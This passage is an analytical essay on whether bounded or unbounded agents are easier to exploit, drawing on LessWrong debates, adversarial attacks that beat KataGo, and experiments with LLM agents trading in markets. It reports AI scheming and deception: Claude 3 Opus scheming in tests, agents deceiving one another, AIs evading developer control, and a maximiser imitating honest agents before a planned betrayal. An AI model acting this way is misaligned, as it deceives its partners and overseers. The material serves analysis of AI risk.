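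Manheim thinks gaps of this kind are unavoidable. In two-player Texas Hold'em poker, for example, there are about 2.8 trillion ways to deal the cards before anybody bets. A good player also has to work out what the other player's bets reveal, allow for bluffing, and predict how the other player will react to its own bets. No agent can represent all of this exactly, so every agent approximates. The approximation is most likely to be wrong in situations far from those it was based on, and an opponent can try to steer the agent into them.

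Manheim accepts that weaker optimisers, such as satisficers and quantilisers, may be less likely to exploit others, but he doesn't consider weaker optimisation an effective defence against being exploited. A satisficing buyer, for example, buys any item that seems worth its price, so it will still buy the lamp that the seller has made to seem worth the price.

### Cuckoos, giant eggs and leaking tanks

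A stack of heuristics may not estimate values, but an exploiter can still present it with a trigger that appears without the thing it usually indicates. Reed warblers feed the open mouths in their nest, which are normally those of their own chicks. A cuckoo lays an egg there, the cuckoo chick pushes out the warblers' eggs, and the warblers keep feeding the chick even when it is several times their size. The cuckoo doesn't need to understand any of this, because selection has favoured this behaviour.

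Some host birds throw out eggs that look different from their own. This extra rule helps them, but it also favours cuckoos whose eggs look more like the host's. The hosts can then gain from a finer rule, and the cuckoos from closer imitation.

An artificial trigger can work better than the natural one. The biologist Niko Tinbergen described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. A preference for larger eggs does little harm as long as no real egg is anywhere near that large, so there would have been little selection for an upper limit.

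Others can exploit an agent with a set point by changing the quantity it regulates or by tampering with the sensor that measures it. For example, faul_sname's homeostatic agent writes articles to pay for water, and someone who sells water could drill a hole in its tank. Buying water is a sensible response to a low tank, so if the tank leaks 10 litres a day and water costs $2 a litre, the agent pays an extra $20 a day for as long as it can earn the money.

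The water seller could also tamper with the gauge. An agent whose gauge is stuck on full never buys water and dies of thirst, while one whose gauge is stuck on empty keeps buying water as its tank overflows. In the second case, the agent's drive has a set point but never switches off, so a bounded agent can consume as relentlessly as an unbounded one. A limit on daily purchases would reduce the damage, but it could be dangerous in a real drought.

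### What the exploiter must know and how much it can take

Rules and models differ mainly in how an exploiter finds the gap and how the victim can close it.

| | Stack of heuristics | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the exploiter must know | What sets off each rule | Where the agent's predictions are wrong |
| How the victim can notice | A rule happens to cover the warning sign | Results differ from its predictions |
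| How the victim can adapt | Further training or selection changes its rules | It corrects its model and chooses again |

Somebody who watches the water agent for a week can see what makes it buy water. Finding the errors in a planner's model usually takes more work, unless the planner's method is public. Some electricity markets set prices with an optimisation program whose criteria everyone knows. Manheim cites Enron, an American energy company that made money by planning around such a program. An owner of power plants or power lines can influence the price by choosing when to close them for maintenance.

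A planner might notice the leak by comparing the water it bought with the water it drank. The buyer of the lamp could learn from its losses too. With a standard deviation of $10, the buyer would overvalue a random purchase by $25 or more only about once in 160 purchases. Two such losses in a row would happen by chance only about once in 26,000 pairs of purchases, so after the second the buyer should suspect the seller. But the buyer has to find out what the items were worth, and someone who pays for an unnecessary car repair may never learn that the car was fine.

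The size of the loss depends on whether the agent is bounded. An agent that needs 50 litres of water has no reason to pay extra for a million. A paperclip maximiser has no such limit. Suppose it owns a factory that will make a billion paperclips, and a swindler offers it a trillion paperclips for the factory. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the offer is real, the exchange has an expected value of 10 billion paperclips, so it gives up the factory. The water agent might also hand over everything it owns, but only if it is desperate for water.

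Fixed triggers make an agent easier to exploit repeatedly, and an unlimited objective makes it easier to take a lot from the agent at once. The LessWrong commenter's giant stack of heuristics could have both weaknesses. A firm whose routine is to invest in whatever promises the most revenue would attract swindlers who make large promises, and it would fall for the same promise again until somebody changed the routine.

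### The reply about truly unbounded agents

A commenter in faul_sname's thread linked the exploitability of homeostatic agents to their predictability, which faul_sname had counted in their favour. An opponent can use that predictability just as a partner can. The commenter argued that "you can enumerate their weaknesses", and that nothing predictable in this way could be made robust against opponents.

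That goes too far, because an agent can know what the trigger is without being able to supply it. If the water agent keeps its tank and gauge behind a locked door, its neighbours can predict exactly when it will buy water but can't make it buy more. The objection is much stronger where anyone can produce the trigger, as with the open mouths in a warbler's nest.

The commenter defended maximisers by arguing that a truly unbounded one would foresee the manipulation. That takes unlimited computation, which an unlimited goal doesn't provide. Suppose two customers with the same valuation errors visit the seller who has 100 items. One wants a single lamp, and the other wants as many lamps as possible, forever. Each can expect to lose $25 on the first visit. The second customer then comes back and loses another $25, because wanting more lamps hasn't improved its estimates.

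An unlimited goal may give the second customer a reason to reduce its errors. If halving them costs $1,000 and saves $12.50 on each purchase, the investment pays for itself after 80 purchases. The customer who wants one lamp would not make that investment. This is probably the best argument for the commenter's reply, but it shows only that the insatiable customer has more reason to study the seller. Its success depends on its abilities, and the seller also has a reason to study its best customer.

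With unlimited computation, the customer could work out what kind of seller it was dealing with. It might conclude that a well-informed seller who always charges just under the customer's estimate is probably selling something the customer overvalues, and refuse to buy. But computation alone can't reveal whether a lamp in a sealed box works, so unless the customer found a way to test the lamps, it would avoid the bad ones only by giving up the good ones too.

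No real agent could have unlimited computation either. *Embedded Agency* contrasts agents that are part of their world with an idealised kind that can model its environment in every detail and never has to reason about itself. The commenter's truly unbounded agent resembles the idealised kind. A real agent's environment includes opponents who may be modelling the agent, so it has to simplify its own model somewhere, and an opponent may find out where.

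The commenter allowed for an agent in between, with enough foresight that others might stumble into conflict with it but not enough to win. Any maximiser that people could build would have limited foresight, so the thread's examples of exploitation are still relevant.

### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

Go, a board game about surrounding territory and capturing stones, is a good test of how much planning protects an agent. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and these outputs guide its search through possible sequences of moves. The search uses the exact rules of Go, so any gap between KataGo's model and the game must lie in how it evaluates positions.

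Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but couldn't see the network's weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

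The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the protected version, they got an attacker with a completely different trick. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This attack also worked against KataGo without the extra rule, and even when KataGo searched a great deal:

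| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Without search, KataGo is close to a stack of heuristics, like AlphaGo's policy network, so the table compares a set of learned responses with a planner built on top of them. Planning helped, but not nearly enough to protect KataGo from the attack. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

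Even amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the research team, so once somebody has found the gap, an exploiter doesn't need access to the victim's network.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack stopped working, but training the attacker further produced a variant that won 47% of games against an updated KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

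*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. After more than twice as much practice on rings, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but retraining that attacker brought its win rate back up to 92%. Another attacker, trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo, won 91% of games using a new trick in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

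For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat KataGo. The final version of KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computation won 81% of games against it when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. For the third defence, they built a professional-level program around a different type of network, and it was also vulnerable to rings.

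People find the variants of the ring attack similar and about equally easy to defend against. But the network seems to have learned separate defences for the variants it had met, much as host birds reject one kind of strange egg and accept the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this weakness comes from self-play. A program that learns mostly by playing itself seldom meets traps it would never set itself.

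The attackers had a great advantage because they could practise on a victim that stayed the same. A person who lost a game to the ring trick would be on guard in the next, but KataGo's network doesn't change between games unless somebody retrains it. Access to the rules doesn't help it detect that it keeps losing in the same way.

Ordinary playing strength also does not show how exploitable a program is. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) examined programs that play the battle phase of a card game, Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. The paper attributes the difference to search, which fits the results from Go. However, it measured exploitability in only one training run for each defence.

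### Agents that buy and sell for people

In a market, an agent can't always practise against a frozen copy of the agent it wants to exploit, but it may not need to. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented businesses such as Mexican restaurants. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. But every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

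If a restaurant knew that a customer's agent took the first acceptable offer, it could spend its money on faster replies and let the food get worse, without knowing anything about the customer's tastes. Taking the first acceptable offer is often reasonable when offers arrive in no particular order, as with the hotel rooms in Thorstad's example of satisficing, but it works badly when sellers can control whose offer arrives first.

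A buyer who knows less than the seller can still refuse to trade, but some language models trade even when refusing would leave them better off. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which expert sellers know more than their customers. In some conditions, customers kept going to the experts even though they earned less on average than they would have by staying out. Some experts also traded at a loss when staying out would have left them with zero.

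Markets of language models can also misprice goods without a clever opponent. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents traded in a double auction, where both buyers and sellers announce prices. Their markets settled at the competitive price less reliably than markets of people do. A better-informed trader might profit if prices stay away from the competitive level, but the mispricing alone doesn't prove this.

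There is more direct evidence that language models can deceive each other. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models adopted deceptive strategies when incentives favoured deception, and others could manipulate the trust between models. Most of these experiments were simplified games that lacked the enforcement and feedback of a real marketplace, such as bad reviews from cheated customers.

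Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. In December 2025, Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. They haggled without checking back with anyone and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. (One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had evidently modelled his taste well but not his possessions.)

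Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two runs gave about half the participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

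This falls well short of the seller who knows all the buyer's errors. Nobody had seriously set the agents against each other, and Opus may simply have asked for more and conceded less. But the people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse deals, so they would have had little reason to replace it. People with Haiku rated their deals 4.06 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

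## Whether competition and training favour unbounded agents

People may not notice one bad deal, but over time they replace agents that perform badly, and developers retrain them. faul_sname originally asked whether such pressures turn agents with several modest drives into agents with one limitless goal.

Nostalgebraist had asked a related question in 2022. Much of the writing on AI alignment seemed to take for granted that an artificial general intelligence would have a particular structure:

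- It has a single final goal.
- Nothing inside the system can change that goal.
- An outermost process works towards the goal, or the system behaves as if one did.
- That process decides which of the system's abilities to use, and when.

The abilities can have aims other than the system's overall goal. If a system whose goal is to maximise paperclips plays chess well, that is because it has a chess routine that aims to win, since the overall goal contains no information about how to play. Nostalgebraist therefore wondered why the outermost process, or wrapper, should exist. Humans became far more capable than other apes without one, and they often welcome changes in their goals. An agent that already has a fixed goal will want to protect it, but this doesn't explain how the agent came to have a fixed goal.

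The answer matters because an AI without a wrapper might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as people are. In a second post, *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) argued that values have to be revisable in the way beliefs are. One reader replied that most AIs with changeable goals would be nothing like people, and imagined a paperclip maximiser that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. This machine is not a wrapper-mind, since what it sees can change its goal, but it is insatiable both before and after the switch.

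### Alice and the werewolf

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that an agent's goals may start out unstable and become stable, because agents with stable goals are better at steering the future. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants different things. If human-Alice keeps turning a switch on and werewolf-Alice keeps turning it off, both waste their effort. Human-Alice might chain up the werewolf or find a cure, or the two might agree to become a single agent that always pursues a compromise.

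The example depends on the two Alices wanting incompatible things. A thirsty agent has no reason to undo the work it did when it was hungry. Its drives may compete for time, but it can trade food against water at a consistent rate and still want only a limited amount of each. Bensinger's argument is therefore about consistency, like the money pump arguments, and doesn't show that an agent will want more.

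Nostalgebraist also doubted that stable optimisers are more powerful. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is an optimiser, but the people who use it review the result, gather more data, restate the problem and run it again. Similarly, a good manager doesn't want staff to reduce a project to a formula and then maximise it. And an AI clever enough to rebuild itself as a maximiser would know that the new version might not share its values, so it would have the same reason to hesitate as a person.

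A commenter asked what the AI would do if it had all the time and guarantees it wanted. Under the second post, Vladimir Nesov described a similar argument, without endorsing it, that even if the first general AIs are not wrapper-minds, they may build some, because anything less efficient would waste most of the universe. Alex Turner saw little evidence for this. As far as he knew, nobody had ever observed a trained system with one goal that was active in every context.

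The argument from waste also assumes that the builder wants as much of something as possible. An agent that only wants a secure supply of water, and has one, loses nothing if a distant galaxy goes unused. So the argument might explain why an unbounded agent without a wrapper would create one, but not why a bounded agent would become unbounded.

### Training in many environments

Thane Ruthenis gave a different answer in *in defense of wrapper minds*. If R is the reward that training uses, the argument runs as follows:

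1. Training changes an agent less and less as the agent gets better at earning R.
2. In a sufficiently varied set of environments, any substitute for R will sometimes lead the agent away from R.
3. So only an agent that pursues R itself will do well everywhere.
4. Some environments offer few resources, so any other goal costs the agent reward there, and training removes it.

Suppose the designer of the row of cells paints the end with the larger reward green, and varies which end that is. An agent that always walks towards green earns every large reward. The designer then adds some rows where the larger reward is at the red end and a bell rings at the start. An agent that always walks towards green now misses some large rewards, so training favours a different rule. The agent might learn to pursue the larger reward itself, but "walk towards green unless a bell rings" would earn just as much.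 If the designer then added rows with misleading bells, the agent could learn another exception.

Ruthenis thinks an agent would eventually run out of memory for such exceptions. It would then need a way to produce new heuristics as it went along, and training would favour a generator whose heuristics earned R. If so, an agent that faces enough new situations can't remain only a stack of heuristics. Ruthenis doesn't expect perfect wrapper-minds, though, and allows that the process might stop halfway, as it has with people.

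A critic in the comments accepted that a capable agent would need such a generator, but thought the agent's drives could share it. People use their ability to plan for whatever they currently want. That ability evolved because it helped them leave descendants, but they also use it to plan contraception.

The critic also pointed out that an agent with a different goal could earn full reward by acting as if it wanted R. Training that responds only to behaviour can't distinguish this agent from one that does want R. And if "sufficiently varied" means varied enough to leave only agents that pursue R, the conclusion is true by definition.

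Even if an agent pursues R perfectly, how much it wants depends on R. If it earns its full reward by keeping a tank at least half full for a week, it needs roughly a week's supply of water and some protection against leaks. If it earns a point for every litre it collects, it will always want more. The fourth step is that training removes distractions from the reward, not that the reward has no limit.

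### Rare decisions and weak lessons

A commenter in faul_sname's thread thought that long-range drives might take over even if the short-range drives remained. A large network trained until it behaves homeostatically would probably contain both short-range and long-range parts. When a decision affects only the distant future, the short-range parts don't favour any option, so the long-range parts determine the choice.

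faul_sname asked what would train the long-range parts. If they affect the agent's reward only in rare cases, the learning signal is weak, and they shouldn't become very sophisticated. For example, if a long-range drive changes the reward in one training run out of 10,000, a million runs contain only 100 lessons for it.

This is a good reply if the drive is useful only in those rare cases. But an agent that learns to manage month-long projects practises looking ahead on every project, and may then apply that skill to a rare decision with much larger consequences. It is less clear whether the agent would also start to care about the next thousand years, because nothing in a month-long project rewards that.

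*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats the question more generally by asking which patterns inside an AI lead to behaviour that makes training keep them. It describes three types of motivation that could all do as well as possible in training:

| Motivation | Why training keeps it | What the AI may do later |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | The AI wants reward, or influence over its own later behaviour, for its own sake | Keep doing whatever gets rewarded |
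| Scheming | The AI wants something in the distant future and must get through training to obtain it | Try to gain lasting power |
| A kludge | Many narrow drives together earn full reward | Carry on much as before, or something worse, depending on the drives |

The kludge resembles a stack of heuristics, and its weakness is that it has no suitable drive for a new environment. If the AI still understands what would earn reward there, training will strengthen whichever general motivation makes it act on that understanding. Over 50 new environments, training might strengthen a general motivation 50 times, but a narrow drive that fits only one of them just once.

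But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as a set of tests and a model that grades answers. A few narrow drives would then be enough to earn high reward. Narrow drives also make decisions faster, because the AI doesn't have to work out how passing a test will help it get paperclips in a hundred years. *ai agents have contextual utility functions* (2026) argues that an agent can come to want different things in different contexts even when selection favours high performance.

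Of the three, only scheming requires a goal that extends far beyond training. An AI that wants a high score on its current task has a much more limited goal. Even a schemer can have different goals in different situations. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, has schemed to protect animal welfare in some tests and to remain harmless in others.

All three motivations can produce the same behaviour in training, so developers can't tell from good training results which one an AI has. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), emphasises this and adds that the model omits the effects of reflection. An AI that thinks about its own drives might change them, and this could matter more than anything that happened in training. The follow-up also predicts that AIs will pick up motivations from one another once they can remember more and communicate better, much as people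 get many of theirs from culture.

### Survival and conflict

Another commenter in the thread expected that if people create many different agents, the ones that last in the long run will be those that are fundamentally trying to last. faul_sname agreed, but didn't see why an agent that also had a separate limitless goal would outlast one that was only trying to survive. A paperclip maker, for example, uses steel for paperclips that it could have used for repairs.

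This is a strong objection to the idea that competition favours paperclip makers, but a weaker one to the idea that it favours unbounded agents in general, because survival can itself be a limitless goal. An agent that wants the lowest possible risk of ever dying can always add another defence. The thirsty agent that plans ten days ahead also tries to survive, but only to a limited extent.

The commenter who brought up the propaganda-screening bot made a different argument, based on conflict. As attackers get better, defenders have to optimise harder, so asking why a defensive bot would turn evil is more useful than asking why a coding assistant would. faul_sname asked what anyone would gain by making such a bot a self-directed agent. The commenter answered that its owner might want it to check factual claims, work out who runs the propaganda campaign, and warn friends. It is hard to specify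 in advance how far the bot should go.

An opponent can force a chess program to search further ahead without changing its goal of checkmate. Stronger opposition therefore needn't widen an agent's goal, but it can remove the limit on how much the agent seeks if what counts as enough depends on what the opponent has. Suppose two countries start with equal stockpiles of weapons, and each wants 10% more than the other. Each would stop on reaching its set point, but whenever one gets there, the other falls behind and builds more. After each has responded 20 times, both stockpiles are more than 40 times their original size. Neither country wants unlimited weapons, but an observer who saw only the totals might think that both did.

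But two unbounded agents may have good reason not to fight. A reader of *wrapper-minds are the enemy* suggested that if a paperclip maximiser had a 60% chance of beating a staple maximiser in a war, they would split the universe 60/40 instead. If the war would destroy a fifth of everything, the paperclip maximiser could expect 48% of the universe from fighting and the staple maximiser 32%. Both would then do better under any split that gives the paperclip maximiser between 48% and 68%. They would still need a way to enforce the agreement, and a third party with no chance of winning a war could expect nothing from such a bargain.

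### When one late betrayal pays

faul_sname expected homeostatic agents to have an advantage because others would be more willing to trade with them. All agents may break agreements, but it is easier to foresee when a homeostatic one will.

To see when a maximiser would betray a partner, suppose the two trade once a month and each trade is worth 1 to the maximiser. It has a monthly discount factor of 0.99. If it ever cheats, the partner stops trading with it for good. With N trades left, including this month's, continuing to trade honestly is worth

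(1 − 0.99^N) / (1 − 0.99)

| Trades left | Value of continuing |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100 |
| 100 | 63.4 |
| 36 | 30.4 |
| 35 | 29.7 |
| 10 | 9.6 |

Suppose the maximiser gets a single chance to cheat, which would bring in 30 at once but forfeit the value of continuing. It cheats only if 35 or fewer trades are left. If it could cheat in any month, it would wait for the last trade, because one more honest trade followed by cheating a month later is worth 1 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.7, more than the 30 from cheating now. If the trades could go on forever, it would never cheat for 30.

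A partner who knows these numbers can foresee when cheating would be profitable and leave less to steal towards the end. A homeostatic agent whose needs are met may have no use for the extra 30 and so stay honest to the last trade. But if it urgently needs 5 for water, it may cheat with 100 trades left, so its partner has to track the agent's needs rather than the number of trades remaining.

faul_sname was worried about a maximiser whose reason for cheating lies in the distant future. Suppose a paperclip maximiser gains a million paperclips from each monthly trade, and the trades could go on forever. It then discovers that betraying its partner now, but not later, would bring it 100 billion extra paperclips in 100 years' time. (If it expected to make 10¹⁵ paperclips in total, this would be an increase of 0.01%, the figure in faul_sname's example.)

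| Monthly discount factor | Value of continuing to trade | Value of the betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 million | 580,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10 billion | 89 billion |

The less patient maximiser keeps trading, and the more patient one betrays its partner. To foresee the betrayal, the partner would have had to know what the maximiser was predicting about the next century. This supports faul_sname's concern, but only for maximisers that care about the distant future and make plans that depend on it. If only future trade is at stake, patience makes a maximiser more trustworthy. With a discount factor of 0.9999 and trades worth 1 each, it would betray its partner only for an immediate gain of more than 10,000.

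### Imitators and contracts

faul_sname also thought that a maximiser would find it hard to pass as a homeostatic agent, because it would have to work out which drives to display and keep deciding whether to break character. A commenter replied that it could copy the homeostatic agents around it and would only have to decide when a rare opportunity came up.

A good record would then be only weak evidence of honesty. Suppose a partner thinks an agent is equally likely to be an honest trader or an imitator, and that an imitator gets a worthwhile chance to cheat in one trade out of 1,000. An imitator would have a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of getting no such opportunity in 300 trades. So after 300 honest trades, the partner should still think there is a 43% chance that the agent is an imitator.

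Critics in the thread also argued that maximisers could set up institutions to help them cooperate. In the earlier example, a court that reliably fined cheats 40 would make cheating for a gain of 30 pointless, however many trades were left. faul_sname asked whether a maximiser of Apple's share price could cooperate with a maximiser of sand crabs without a deep understanding of sand crab biology. The commenter replied that humans manage it.

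A contract makes this easier, because the court only needs to know whether the crab maximiser delivered what it promised. But the court also has to be able to collect the fine. If a maximiser expects to become more powerful than the court, it can wait until then to break its promises, so institutions work best while no single agent dominates.

Homeostatic agents may also not get the chance to show that they are reliable trading partners. The commenter who proposed the giant stack of heuristics compared language models to homeostatic agents whose drives come from users' prompts. The commenter expected people to prefer using AI this way to trading with independent agents. In that case, which agents exist would depend on owners' preferences, and reliability in trade would matter less.

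### Countries, landlords and firms

When another commenter asked for examples of agents without a wrapper, faul_sname's first example was the country where they pay taxes. Its leaders want to win at least half the vote, but once they have that, they have no drive to maximise their approval or their party's time in power.

faul_sname's other example, the landlord who wants money only for what it buys, is more convincing. Many politicians do try to stay in office for as long as they can, and some change the rules to do so. A country's behaviour also depends on how its institutions limit the people who lead it. Voters and courts may stop a leader who would never have stopped voluntarily. The country then behaves as if it were bounded, although one of its most influential parts isn't.

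Corporations are a harder case for faul_sname's view, because faul_sname concedes that some of them, such as the banana company Chiquita, never have enough. A commenter asked whether these firms have more money or power, on average, than firms that run on more modest heuristics. This is the right question about selection, because a modest firm can lose influence without ever failing.

Suppose modest firms hold 99% of an economy's wealth and stay the same size, paying out whatever they earn. Insatiable firms hold the other 1% and reinvest everything, so they grow by 5% a year. After 100 years, the insatiable firms hold 57% of the wealth, and after 200 years they hold more than 99%, even though no modest firm has closed or shrunk.

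But firms that always want more may also take more risks. faul_sname had linked to the Enron scandal, and a commenter asked whether every unbounded consequentialist ends that way, though not all of them need to. If scandals and failed gambles destroy 5% of the insatiable firms' wealth each year, their wealth is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 annually, so they slowly decline instead of taking over. If they lost only 1% a year, they would still grow by almost 4%.

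Competition between firms therefore favours insatiable ones when growth compounds and the losses from recklessness are small. Taxes, competition law and shareholders who want dividends can change this result. A lack of room to grow can too, since no firm can keep growing by 5% a year in a market that doesn't grow. Most large economies contain both kinds of firm, which suggests that neither has a decisive advantage under present conditions.

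### Whether paperclips would survive competition

A 2026 dispute on LessWrong was about which limitless goals competition would favour. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), the user lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but doubts that one would emerge from training, self-improvement and competition. As its understanding of physics changed, the agent would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make it more effective but less devoted to paperclips. Because of these burdens, lumpenspace expects it to lose to agents that value intelligence for its own sake.

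A critic objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds somebody could design, and that nobody thinks competition makes all goals equally likely. This fairly describes what many defenders of the thesis mean, but it doesn't settle what competition favours.

lumpenspace regards the possibility of one agent taking control early as the strongest objection. An agent with a silly goal only has to win once. lumpenspace replies that the winner would still have to watch for new rivals, repair itself and control its descendants, so it couldn't stop being intelligent. But needing intelligence is different from valuing it above paperclips, and once the rivals are gone, there may be nobody left to punish the difference.

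The speed of selection matters too. Suppose devotion to paperclips reduces an agent's annual growth rate by a hundredth, from 5% to 4.95%. A rival that starts at the same size and grows by 5% a year would need almost 1,500 years to become twice as large. Selection this weak would matter only if nobody took control before then. A larger reduction would make selection faster, but lumpenspace doesn't estimate how much growth is lost. The essay does list observations that would count against its argument, such as capable models that keep their exact training goals as their understanding changes, or agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence.

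A commenter thought that simple agents might do better than intelligent ones. The commenter argued that ants are very successful, and that software can copy itself much faster and with fewer resources than ants can reproduce, so the winners might be huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents. lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

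Both outcomes would produce unbounded agents. An agent that always wants more intelligence never has enough, and simple agents that copy themselves whenever they can will spread until something stops them. The simple copiers would also belong in the heuristic row of the table of agents, because they don't need to predict anything. If lumpenspace is right, competition would eliminate the paperclip maximiser, but its successors would be just as hard to satisfy.

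### Ruthlessness and imitation

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argues that the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) comes from how an AI achieves difficult things. An AI that founds successful companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random. Byrnes thinks it must either search for actions that will achieve its goals or imitate people who already know what to do.

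Byrnes thinks search makes an AI ruthless by default, because the search will use any means the objective doesn't rule out. An AI that wants people to be happy might drug them, and one trained not to lie may instead learn not to get caught. AIs that imitate people don't have this problem, because most of the people they imitate aren't ruthless. He thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, but he doesn't expect imitation to lead to superintelligence.

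Byrnes asks whether millions of language models, sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, could develop new sciences and technologies as humanity did. The models would constantly have to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. He thinks that they could succeed only by keeping ideas that helped them achieve something, and that the influence of the original human examples would gradually fade.

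Commenters objected that developers were already using more reinforcement learning to train language models, so imitation might explain less of the models' ability than Byrnes assumed. They also argued that a model that starts as a good imitation of people might keep human-like goals while it learns to search, since humanity made progress over thousands of years without everyone becoming ruthless. Byrnes replied that evolution gave people social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI something equivalent.

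Anthropic has described a more human-like picture, the *persona selection model* (2026), in which a language model works like an author who can portray many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. If that remains accurate as training continues, the assistant's drives might be limited, as most people's are. But the model could also portray a character with unbounded drives, such as a tycoon who always wants more money.

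Byrnes's argument concerns the means an AI will use, and doesn't show that it will want an unlimited amount. A homeostatic agent could be completely ruthless about getting water and still stop when its tank was full. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) relies on this possibility. It proposes that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources, so that the AI doesn't have to get around their control to satisfy them itself. Redwood compares such preferences to hunger, which evolved to be very important to people but can be satisfied by a meal. People also evolved a desire for status, and someone who wants to be the richest person in the world can't be satisfied so easily, especially if someone else wants the same thing.
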